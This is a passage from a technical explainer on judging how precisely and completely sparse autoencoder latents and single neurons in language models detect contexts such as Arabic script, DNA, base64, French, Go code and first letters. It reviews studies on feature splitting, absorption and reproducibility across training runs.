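The first latent responds to Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages in the same script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. This 81% precision is about 620 times what a unit firing at random would reach, a ratio called the lift. Precision is 25% for the weakest activations, still about 190 times the 0.13% base rate, and 98% for activations above 5.

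The latent also misses part of the script. In a set of random examples, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix *al-*, the Arabic definite article. Another latent specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those five tokens. When a letter is split into multiple tokens, the main latent typically fires only on the last, while a third latent fires on the first. In a passage made up entirely of letters split into two tokens, the main latent's recall could therefore be at most 50%.

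The main latent's recall thus understates how well the whole autoencoder represents Arabic script. The latent's failure to fire on *al-* is also consistent with absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of the general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar latent that fires only on apostrophes but misses some of them.

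### From correlation to recall

Bricken and colleagues report a Pearson correlation rather than recall. The correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy, thresholded at zero, is 0.74 over about 40 million tokens. At the base rate of 0.13%, a sample of that size contains about 52,000 tokens of Arabic script. They use a correlation because it reflects both kinds of error and the strength of each activation.

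For yes-or-no events, one can recover the connection with precision and recall. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens in the context, $f$ the share on which the unit fires, and $t$ the share for which both are true. Precision is then $t/f$, recall is $t/\pi$, and the correlation is

$$\varphi = \frac{t - f\pi}{\sqrt{f(1-f)\,\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

If the context and the firings are both rare, $1-f$ and $1-\pi$ are close to 1. The term $f\pi$ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the actual overlap $t$ is larger by a factor equal to the lift. With a lift in the hundreds, we can ignore $f\pi$, which leaves

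$$\varphi \approx \frac{t}{\sqrt{f\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{f} \cdot \frac{t}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

For the invented unit with 80% precision and 72% recall, both the exact formula and the approximation give 0.759. If the Arabic latent's activations were all equally strong, its recall would be about 0.74² / 0.81, or 68%.

Real activations are graded, so 68% is only a guide. Variation among the correct firings lowers the correlation. If a latent had perfect precision and recall but its activations were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, its correlation would be only 0.87, and we would infer a recall of only 75%. But false positives lower the correlation less when they are weak, and most of them are weak here. Either effect can be larger. Suppose the invented unit fires at 1, 3.5 and 7.5 in the three bands of the earlier threshold table (0 to 2, 2 to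 5 and above 5). Its correlation with the context is then 0.73, from which we would infer a recall of 67% when the true figure is 72%.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared correlation between a rarely active latent and a rare yes-or-no label can't be much higher than the latent's recall, regardless of how strong the activations are. The Arabic latent therefore fires on at least about 55% of the tokens that the proxy labels as Arabic.

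### Who is wrong when they disagree

Precision and recall both assume that the labels are correct. When a rule assigns the labels, an apparent error may be a mistake in the rule, and the only way to tell is to read the text. The other three latents have correlations between 0.38 and 0.8 with their proxies, and much of the difference comes from the proxies.

| Context | Correlation with proxy | Errors of the proxy | Errors of the main latent |
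|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | Rejects DNA with spaces, punctuation or missing bases | Misses the first tokens of some sequences |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Rejects shared punctuation | Misses *al-* and the first parts of split letters; has weak false positives |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Rejects shared spaces and punctuation | Probably misses the first parts of split letters; fires weakly on other scripts |
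| Base64 | 0.38 | Accepts hexadecimal strings | Misses single digits |

When the DNA latent and its proxy disagreed, the proxy was usually wrong. Bricken and colleagues examined a grid of random examples at four activation levels, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements, the latent did indicate a DNA sequence. For instance, the proxy rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. In the one example where the proxy was positive and the latent was inactive, the text was also DNA, and the latent began to fire on the next token. The model reads from left to right, so it may have had too little evidence at first.

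In the string 5'-TCT, the latent fires on the punctuation just before the DNA, and switching it off worsens the prediction of the letters that follow. This firing is a false positive if the context is defined as "inside a DNA sequence", but correct if it is defined as "DNA comes next".

For Hebrew, both the proxy and the latent make errors. Many of the strong activations that the proxy classifies as non-Hebrew appear to be on spaces or punctuation within Hebrew text, so they are probably correct. But the latent also fires weakly on other languages, especially ones with their own scripts, and these are real false positives. Some of the latent's misses may be on the token that begins most Hebrew letters when the tokenizer splits them. A companion latent fires on that token and predicts the rest of the letter.

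The researchers attribute the low correlation for base64 mostly to the proxy. A hexadecimal string uses only digits and the letters A to F, all of which are valid base64 characters. Suppose the string is made of two-character tokens that each account for one in 100,000 tokens of the corpus. Random base64 would produce each one with probability 1/64², or 1 in 4,096, so every further token multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 24, and the proxy rates the string as increasingly likely to be base64. However, the autoencoder has a separate latent for hexadecimal strings. If 90% of the base64 latent's firings were correct, the square-root formula would imply a recall of only 16%, but that figure would count hexadecimal strings as base64 that the latent had missed.

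The base64 latent also misses some base64 tokens, and a smaller autoencoder shows why. With 512 latents, a single latent seems to fire on all base64 tokens. With 4,096 latents, three divide these tokens between them, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The main one fires more on letters, and another fires more on digits. This distinction helps with prediction because the tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another. The researchers could not explain the third latent until they decoded its strongest examples and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. One of the tokens that activates it most strongly, ICAgICAg, stands for six spaces.

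Enlarging the autoencoder lowered the recall of the main base64 latent, although the three latents together appear to cover the same tokens as the original one. The smaller autoencoder is better for someone who wants a single base64 detector, but the larger one reveals distinctions that the researchers had not thought to look for.

### Weak activations

Flaws in the proxies explain some of the apparent errors at low activation, but not the Hebrew latent's response to other scripts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may be slightly off from the ideal one. If it is off by 10 degrees, the latent's response to its own feature falls by less than 2%, but the latent can respond to an unrelated feature at up to 17% of full strength. Strong activations would therefore still look right, and the false positives would be concentrated near zero.

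To judge how much these errors matter, the researchers weighted each firing of the Arabic latent by its activation and found that most of the total activation comes from Arabic script. For the invented unit, with the three activation strengths used above, the same weighting raises precision from 80% to 93%. The weighted figure better indicates how often the latent wrongly influences this model's output, because the effect here grows with the activation. But anyone who treats every activation above zero as a detection of Arabic will still be wrong about one time in five.

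### No single neuron does the same job

Some networks have neurons that respond mostly to one context, so the autoencoder might merely have rediscovered a good neuron. Bricken and colleagues looked for one in three ways:

- They searched every neuron's 20 strongest examples for Arabic script. Only one neuron had any, and it had a single Arabic example among 18 in English and one in Cyrillic.
- They examined the latent's decoder direction. It has a coefficient of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest coefficients are negative.
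- They found the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with the latent's over about 40 million examples. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small sliver.

The researchers consider the third test the most reliable. In earlier experiments, it sometimes found a similar neuron that the decoder direction did not reveal.

The same mixed-language neuron is the closest match for the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of just 0.1. Languages suit superposition well because they rarely occur together, so they can share neurons without much confusion. The neuron closest to the base64 latent has a correlation of 0.18 and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. DNA is a tiny part of what activates the neuron closest to the DNA latent.

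These four latents seem typical in this respect. Neel Nanda replicated the study on another one-layer model and found that about 4% of the latents could each be explained well by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons, while the remaining 92% were spread over many.

### The same latents in a second model

A latent might also be an accident of one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point and gave it its own autoencoder. They matched each latent from the first model with the latent from the second whose activations correlated most strongly with it over about 41 million tokens. The latents for all four contexts had close matches, with correlations of 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for both DNA and Hebrew, and 0.85 for base64. If anything, the second Arabic latent is more precise at low activations than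 the first.

These four latents have better matches than average. Across all latents that fire often enough to study, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. By the square-root formula, a correlation of 0.72 could mean that each latent fires on 72% of the tokens on which the other does. The researchers suggest that some latents may match poorly because the autoencoders split features differently or because the networks themselves differ.

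Studies from 2026 remove one of these possibilities by training several autoencoders on the same network. The latents' directions then share the same axes, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

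The unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing four times as many of them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents. Automatic explanations of unstable latents more often mention substrings, capital letters or punctuation. Base64 and DNA are also surface patterns, so other latents of this kind may not recur as well as the base64 and DNA latents did.

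As a group, however, unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often represent this region with different sets of directions, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same positions on a map. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that the starting point and the training penalty affect individual directions more than the subspaces they span. If so, a precision figure for an unstable latent reflects one training run more than it reflects the language model.

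Recurrence also depends heavily on the matching criterion. Two latents with similar decoder directions can have different encoder directions, so they can fire on different tokens and differ in precision and recall. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a stricter test, which counts two latents as a match only if one-to-one matchings of the encoder directions and of the decoder directions both pair them, with both cosine similarities above 0.7.

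*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data and also required encoder and decoder directions to agree. It compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was close to the reference's after 25 million tokens, and only modestly worse after 5 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same latents, just as it was poor evidence of correct latents in the synthetic data.

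### Four easy contexts in a small model

Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents because they were easy to analyse. Of the autoencoder's 4,096 latents, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The case studies cover four of the remaining 3,636. A rule works for scripts, DNA and base64 because the characters identify the context. The researchers note that a simple proxy would be hard to define for most of their latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, so they had to assess the typical latent by other means, including blinded human ratings.

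When a context can be recognized from its characters alone, it is also harder to tell whether a latent reflects the network or only its input. An autoencoder trained on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights still learned many latents that respond to a single token. The researchers therefore switched latents off or held them at high values to confirm that doing so changed the model's predictions as expected.

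The transformer is very small, and its single layer makes each latent's effect unusually easy to trace. Members of the same team later applied the method to an eight-layer transformer and reported the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles. They again found interpretable latents, but no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that the team had found them all.

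## Labelled text and single neurons

French and English share an alphabet, and "return" is a keyword in Go, Python and Java, so the language of such tokens can't be identified by a rule based on characters. The surrounding document usually makes the language clear, and many documents come with a language label. For example, Europarl, a public collection of European Parliament debates, records the language of every document.

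Gurnee and colleagues used labels of this kind to look for single neurons that detect a context. They tested more than 100 properties on the seven Pythia models with a method called sparse probing, which finds a neuron and scores it at the same time. The labels came from ten collections:

| Collection | Examples of properties | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | French, Greek | Europarl |
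| Programming language | Go, Python | A program that recognises code, on files from GitHub |
| Type of document | US patents, Wikipedia | Subsets of the Pile |
| Grammar (three collections) | Noun, passive verb | Annotated English text |
| Surface form | All capitals, digits only | Rules about characters |
| LaTeX | Paper title, denominator | Rules about LaTeX commands |
| Compound words | "social security" | Matching word pairs |
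| Facts about people | Occupation, gender | Wikidata, a public database |

### How a sparse probe works

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only $k$ neurons. If their activations are $a_1, \dots, a_k$, a logistic regression probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ and estimates

$$P(\text{context}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_k a_k + b)}}$$

With $k = 1$ and a positive weight, the probe predicts the context whenever the neuron's activation exceeds $-b/w$. The probe's precision, recall and F1 on held-out text are therefore those of the neuron at that threshold. The probe learns the threshold from the labels, so not every activation above zero has to count as a firing.

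The difficult part is choosing the neurons. One layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 of them, which makes about 134 million possible pairs and vastly more sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began by ranking the neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive examples $P$ and negative examples $N$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

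They kept the top 1,024 neurons and compared several ways of choosing $k$ of them. The quickest takes the $k$ neurons with the largest difference. Another, adaptive thresholding, trains a series of probes and drops the neurons with the smallest weights after each one. The slowest, optimal sparse probing, spends up to one minute searching the top 50 neurons for the provably best set.

The choice of method made little difference. For a single neuron, the average F1 over all models and properties, using the best layer for each, was 0.832 with the quickest method and 0.831 with the slowest, which took about 180 times as long. With eight neurons, the best method reached 0.906. A random neuron scored 0.573, but even a useless probe can have a fairly high F1. One that always predicts the context has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of positive examples, so its F1 is 0.33 if a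 fifth of the examples are positive and 0.67 if half are.

No single neuron detected some properties well. The probe needed about 1,024 neurons to distinguish true from false factual statements with 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe picked up signs of an unexpected word rather than falsehood. Probes with few neurons also did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, perhaps because the token's embedding already contains that information.

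### Why the activations are averaged

Grammatical labels apply to single tokens, but a label such as "French" applies to a whole passage. A neuron for French might fire on only some of the passage's tokens, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens and trained the probe to predict the language from the averages, instead of giving every token the passage's label and training on single tokens. For code, they left out the first 50 tokens, which often contain a licence notice.

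Averaging makes such neurons easy to find, but the F1 for passages can be much higher than the F1 for tokens. Suppose a neuron fires with equal strength on 30% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in eight other languages. In a passage of 512 tokens, it fires about 154 times if the passage is French and about 5 times otherwise. The averages for French and non-French passages hardly ever overlap, so the F1 for passages is close to 1. But if all nine languages are equally common, the neuron's precision on single tokens is about 79%, its recall is 30% and its F1 is 0.43.

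The averages also can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, since both have a high average on French text. After the probes had found candidate neurons, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation of each one on every token.

Labels for whole passages can mislead in other ways too. All the French passages come from parliamentary debates, so a probe might find a neuron that detects their style or topics instead of the language. HTML files contain a lot of ordinary English, which may be why HTML and XML had the lowest scores among the programming languages.

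### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Using probes with $k = 1$, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are each active almost only on tokens in one context, such as French text, Go code or US patent office documents. They call these context neurons and show 21 more for other languages, programming languages and types of document. For each one, they compare the distribution of its activations inside and outside the context, then break the comparison down by token.

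The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, shows why the breakdown is useful. It fires on the token "return" if and only if the surrounding text is Go code, whereas a neuron that merely detected the word would also fire on it in Python. Comparing the same token across contexts therefore rules out the possibility that the neuron just responds to a few words that are common in Go, which a high F1 for whole files does not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context neurons serve partly to distinguish between uses of the same token. They also found that switching off a context neuron worsens the model's predictions mostly within that context.

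*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) examined a German context neuron in a Pythia model at several points in training. The neuron directly raises the predicted probability of common German tokens and has almost no direct effect on common English ones. It also contributes indirectly to circuits that continue particular sequences of German tokens. But early in training, the model could already predict these sequences without depending on the neuron. A neuron can therefore be specific to a context without being necessary for everything the model does in that context.

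Gurnee and colleagues had expected French to get its own neuron and compound words such as "social security" to share several, for two reasons. First, the language of a text matters for almost every prediction, so avoiding confusion may justify using a whole neuron. Second, compound words are easier to store in superposition because a token can complete only one word pair at a time, so the network only has to distinguish a strong response to the right pair from weaker responses to other pairs. French text, by contrast, can also be a legal document or a football report. If one neuron served both French and football, the network would have to distinguish one property at full strength from two properties together, which is harder.

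This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since some broad contexts hardly ever occur together. Gurnee and colleagues themselves imagine neurons that each represent one property of Python code and another of romance novels, with the rest of the network determining which is present. Similarly, in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the neuron closest to the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of languages. That transformer has only 512 neurons, compared with 12,288 in the smallest Pythia model, so it has fewer to dedicate to single contexts.

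*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), a study of GPT-2 Small, notes that probes and autoencoders have found many contextual features, but that it remains largely unexplained how a transformer's weights produce them.

### What the errors suggest about a neuron

Most neurons fit their label less well than the Go neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues compare precision with recall to guess why. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or broader than its label, while high precision with low recall suggests that it is narrower than its label, such as a neuron for French nouns.

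Two neurons in the largest Pythia model illustrate this. One, in layer 8, has high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. It would fire on "written" and probably on "by" in "the letter was written by Ann", and on "written" in "the letter written by Ann". The extra words it fires on are closely related to the passive, so the neuron looks broader than its label rather than polysemantic.

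The other neuron, in layer 9, has high precision and low recall for verbs in general. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, verbs used as adjectives, plural main verbs or past participles in certain roles. School grammar has no name for this set of verbs, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a model's categories to match familiar human ones.

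Precision and recall alone don't distinguish a broad neuron from a polysemantic one, so someone has to read the false positives and judge whether they have anything in common with the context. Gurnee and colleagues contrast a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons with one that fires on dice and poetry, and admit that the distinction is currently subjective.

Low precision can also mean that the label combines several properties. The researchers found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model might represent "living female soccer player" through these two neurons and a third for soccer. Each neuron would fire on nearly all such players but also on many other people, so a probe using one neuron would do badly and a probe using all three would do well. Superposition produces the same pattern, so a large improvement from one neuron to several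 isn't enough to demonstrate superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues found higher recall than precision in all of their compound-word neurons, which they regard as consistent with superposition. But some of the imbalance may come from the probes, which they trained with balanced class weights. In the language data, where 11% of the examples are positive, each positive counts about eight times as much as each negative. This weighting moves the threshold towards higher recall and lower precision.

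Breaking activations down by token can correct a neuron's label as well as support it. The researchers searched for neurons that fire on the names of particular kinds of athletes, then calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons fired on anything related to the relevant sport, including the athletes' names. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to detect Canada.

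### High scores on the wrong test text

A high F1 can also be misleading if the negative examples leave out the text on which the neuron makes its mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the property "is a politician". If the data contains only people's names, including some politicians' names, the probe may find a neuron for politics in general. If the negatives are random tokens, it may find a neuron for people, because few random tokens are names of people.

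The compound-word data had negatives that were very similar to the positives. For each of 21 word pairs, it contained 2,000 short passages ending in the pair, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different first word. For "prime factors", the negatives would include "prime minister" and "risk factors". This is a demanding test of whether a neuron responds only to both words together, and many neurons passed it almost perfectly. The best 50 neurons in a layer also did better than the best 50 of an equal number of random combinations of neurons, so having many candidates doesn't fully explain the result.

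But every negative example shared a word with the target, while most phrases in ordinary text don't. When the researchers ran the same neurons over a much larger corpus, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The test correctly measured whether the neuron could tell "prime factors" from similar phrases, but it gave almost no evidence about the neuron's precision on natural text.

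The paper-title neuron described earlier had the opposite problem, because its random negatives included almost no section titles. Its F1 on the test set was above 0.95. But even if paper titles made up half of its firings in raw text, its precision would be only 50%, and its F1 would be at most 0.67 with perfect recall. Relabelling it as a title neuron removes most of the gap. The compound-word neurons are harder to relabel, because no short description covers both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

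A third mistake is to skip the test set and look only at the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues first searched 300 million tokens for the "prime factors" neuron and found strong activations on a range of phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 would probably conclude that the neuron detects one German word stem very precisely, and would miss everything else it responds to.

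A neuron's strongest examples come from the extreme end of its activation distribution, and they become more extreme as the corpus grows. If one unusual phrase activates the neuron slightly more than all others, it will fill the list of strongest examples once the corpus contains it often enough. A random sample of firings doesn't have this bias, though it will usually miss rare triggers.

### Why monosemanticity is so hard to prove

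After examining activations on every token, Gurnee and colleagues describe the French, Go and patent neurons as apparently monosemantic. They don't claim to have proven this, partly because a proof would require an exact definition of the context. French names that activate the French neuron are one difficult case. Comments in code are another, because many of the code neurons don't fire on them. This lowers recall if the label "Go" covers the whole file, but is correct if the label covers only executable code. The researchers see such exceptions as signs of what the neuron mainly does, but anyone calculating a score still has to decide how to count them.

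Even with a perfect definition, one would have to check billions of tokens. Suppose 1,000 randomly sampled firings of a French neuron are all on French text. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of its firings on non-French text is then about 3 in 1,000. If the neuron fires on 1% of a billion-token corpus, up to 30,000 of its firings could be on non-French text. These could all come from one unrelated phrase, which would make the neuron polysemantic in the strict sense even though its precision was at least 99.7%.

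Averages for each token don't solve this problem, because a rare phrase hardly changes the average of a common token. Gurnee and colleagues recommend reading the strongest examples from types of text in which one expects little French, so that thousands of French passages don't outrank the examples of a second trigger. Researchers could still miss a second trigger that activates the neuron only weakly.

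Gurnee and colleagues also think, for theoretical reasons, that even a neuron for an important context may have a rare second function. Important features are the most likely to get a neuron of their own, but for each one there are rare features that almost never occur at the same time, and sharing the neuron with one of these barely reduces the network's performance. In 2023 they knew of no rigorous proof that any neuron in a transformer language model was monosemantic.

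### What changes in larger models

The largest Pythia model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. To see how model size affects the features, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on all seven models while reducing $k$ from 256 to 1. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but the trend differed between properties.

| Properties | Trend in larger models |
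|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons give a good score |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Some of the simplest surface properties | The smallest models seem to use fewer neurons |

The quantization hypothesis is one possible explanation for the mixture. It holds that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves their predictions, and that larger models learn more of them. On this account, parts of speech are useful enough that even a small model learns them, while facts about people and some contexts get a dedicated neuron only in larger models.

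The other process is splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters. A larger model has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and words capitalised for emphasis online. Each of these would have high precision and low recall for the label "all capitals", so the best single neuron would have a lower F1 than in the small model, even though the larger model represents capital letters in more detail. The base64 latents split in the same way when Bricken and colleagues enlarged their autoencoder. A set of labels that suits a small model may therefore be too coarse for a larger one.

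A dedicated neuron also seems to matter less in a larger model. Switching off one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. All seven models come from one family and learned from the same data, and the largest is small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to apply to the leading models of the time, but acknowledged that they might be missing something that appears only in larger models.

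### Latents for single languages

Later studies looked for language-specific latents in larger models. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that superposition makes single neurons unreliable for this purpose. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for a model's features as autoencoder latents, so the case for latents over neurons is not settled.

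The labelled text came from Flores-200, which contains the same sentences in 200 languages. Deng and colleagues used ten of these languages and calculated their scores from the first 100 sentences. Because every language has the same content, a latent that responds to one of them can't simply be responding to a topic, as it could in Europarl. If $\mu_s^L$ is the mean activation of latent $s$ on tokens in language $L$, and $K$ is the number of languages, the score is

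$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

A latent's score for a language is its mean activation in that language minus the average of its means in the other languages. This closely resembles the mean difference that Gurnee and colleagues used to rank neurons before training a probe. For most languages, the top latent scored far higher than the rest, though for some the second also scored high.

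A high score doesn't guarantee high precision or recall. Three invented latents show this for French, with the same number of tokens in each of the ten languages:

| Activation in French | Activation in each other language | Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on every token | None | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 on one token in ten | None | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 on every token | 10 on every token | 10 | 10% | 100% |

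In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found a latent with a mean activation of 16.51 in Chinese, 4.69 in Japanese, 2.49 in Korean and 1.98 in Thai. It was below 1 in Vietnamese and Arabic and zero in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its score for Chinese is about 15.4, but if each language has the same number of tokens, only 63% of its total activation is on Chinese. Characters that Chinese and Japanese share could explain some of the Japanese activation, but not the Thai activation.

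Ranking also produces a top latent for every language, whether or not any latent is specific to that language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. Such a latent might detect something the two languages share, in which case it would have high recall and low precision for either language alone.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the latents respond to a word's own language or to that of the surrounding text. They had GPT-4o write simple sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its translation into other languages. A French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence activated the Spanish latents more than the same noun alone, but less than a Spanish noun did. It also activated the latents for its own language less than it did alone. Both effects were stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and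 stronger in deeper layers.

If a Spanish latent fires on a French noun in a Spanish sentence, the firing is a false positive under the label "Spanish word" but correct under the label "Spanish text".

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selects latents by how often they fire instead of by how strongly. This is closer to precision and recall. The share of French tokens on which a latent fires is its recall for French, and if $p_L$ is that share for language $L$ and all languages have equally many tokens, then

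$$\text{precision for } L = \frac{p_L}{\sum_I p_I}$$

A latent that fires on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of nine other languages has a recall of 60% and a precision of 0.60 / 0.78, or 77%. The study found most of the language-specific latents in the middle and late layers. These latents identified languages about as well as fastText, a widely used text classifier. This is good evidence that they carry information about language, but a latent with low recall on single tokens can still be enough to identify the language of a passage, because the passage contains many tokens on which it can fire.

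## First letters: where sparse autoencoders miss cases

A latent for "starts with S" has only one chance to fire per word, so each miss is visible, whereas a latent for French gets many chances in a passage. Chanin and colleagues used first letters to study such misses in hundreds of autoencoders for real language models.

First letters make a good test because the labels are unambiguous. "Short" starts with S, whereas it was debatable whether French names counted as French or comments in code counted as Go. Every word has exactly one first letter, so a single word list provides 26 contexts, and the positives for one letter are negatives for the other 25. A language model receives each token as a number, not as a string of letters, so if one latent fires on a large share of all S-words, the model has probably learned something about their spelling.

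### The probe and the latents

The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues tested the residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which cover all 26 layers at a range of L0 values. The prompts list a few words, each followed by "has the first letter:" and the answer, and end with a new word for the model to classify. Each word is a single token of English letters, with or without a leading space. Gemma 2 2B identifies first letters well for tokens of any length, though it spells out whole tokens less accurately as they get longer.

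For each letter, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the residual stream at the word's position. They used 80% of the words for training and evaluated both the probes and the latents on the other 20%. The probe serves as a reference because, if it classifies a word correctly, information about the first letter was present in the vector that the autoencoder received. A lack of information therefore can't explain why a latent missed that word.

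They chose the latent for each letter in two ways:

- They compared every latent's encoder direction with the probe's direction and took the latent with the highest cosine similarity. For each letter, one latent or at most a few stood out clearly from the rest.
- They trained a second probe on the latents' activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and took the latent with the largest positive weight. This is sparse probing with $k = 1$, applied to latents instead of neurons.

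Both methods gave nearly identical scores, so an unlucky choice of latent is unlikely to explain the errors below.

### Precision against recall on Gemma Scope

No Gemma Scope autoencoder matched the probe's F1. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. The synthetic data, where the right L0 was known, showed the same trade-off. For Gemma Scope, mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

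Chanin and colleagues warn against reading these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differs between letters. Many letters did best at an L0 of about 30 to 50, while rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. Differences in base rate may explain part of this pattern. At the same false-positive rate, precision is lower for a rare letter, so it gains more from an autoencoder whose latents fire less often.

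The scores also depend on how one counts words. The test counts each token in the vocabulary once, regardless of how common it is, while the measurements on Arabic script counted every occurrence. If a latent misses 10% of the S-words in the vocabulary, but those words make up 40% of the S-words in ordinary text, its recall is 90% by the first count and 60% by the second. Such a gap is plausible, since a separate latent for a common word lowers an autoencoder's training loss more than one for a rare word.

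### The word "short"

One of the better letter latents is number 6510 in a layer 3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 for "starts with S" is 0.81, so its precision and recall are both at least 68%. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S-word except "short". The probe detected the S in "short", and the model could spell the word.

Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of the main latent, 6510. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words, so it added about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 would have.

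To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured the effect on

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's logit for the correct letter and the sum runs over the logits of the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. The researchers then removed the component along the S probe from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Now switching it off made no significant difference. For this word, then, the model gets the S from the latent for "short".

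Absorption also limits attempts to edit the model. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best autoencoders often made the model give the new letter, but the averages hid large differences between words, with the edit working completely on some and not at all on others. Some failures are expected, because switching off the main latent does nothing on a word where it was already inactive.

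### Splitting and absorption

A latent may be silent because of ordinary feature splitting rather than absorption. In one layer 0 autoencoder, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase L and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital L. Each has low recall for "starts with L", but anyone can find both and use them together. The tokens each one misses are predictable from its description, whereas nothing about latent 6510 suggests that it should miss "short".

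Sparse probing can separate the two cases. When Chanin and colleagues let the probe for L use two latents instead of one, its F1 rose by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. For N, even the second latent added less than 0.01. A latent that has absorbed the letter for one word can help the probe detect only that word and its variants, so it barely changes F1. The researchers count an additional latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

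They then measure absorption for each letter in these steps:

1. They find the main latents, which are the best single latent and any others that pass the test for splitting.
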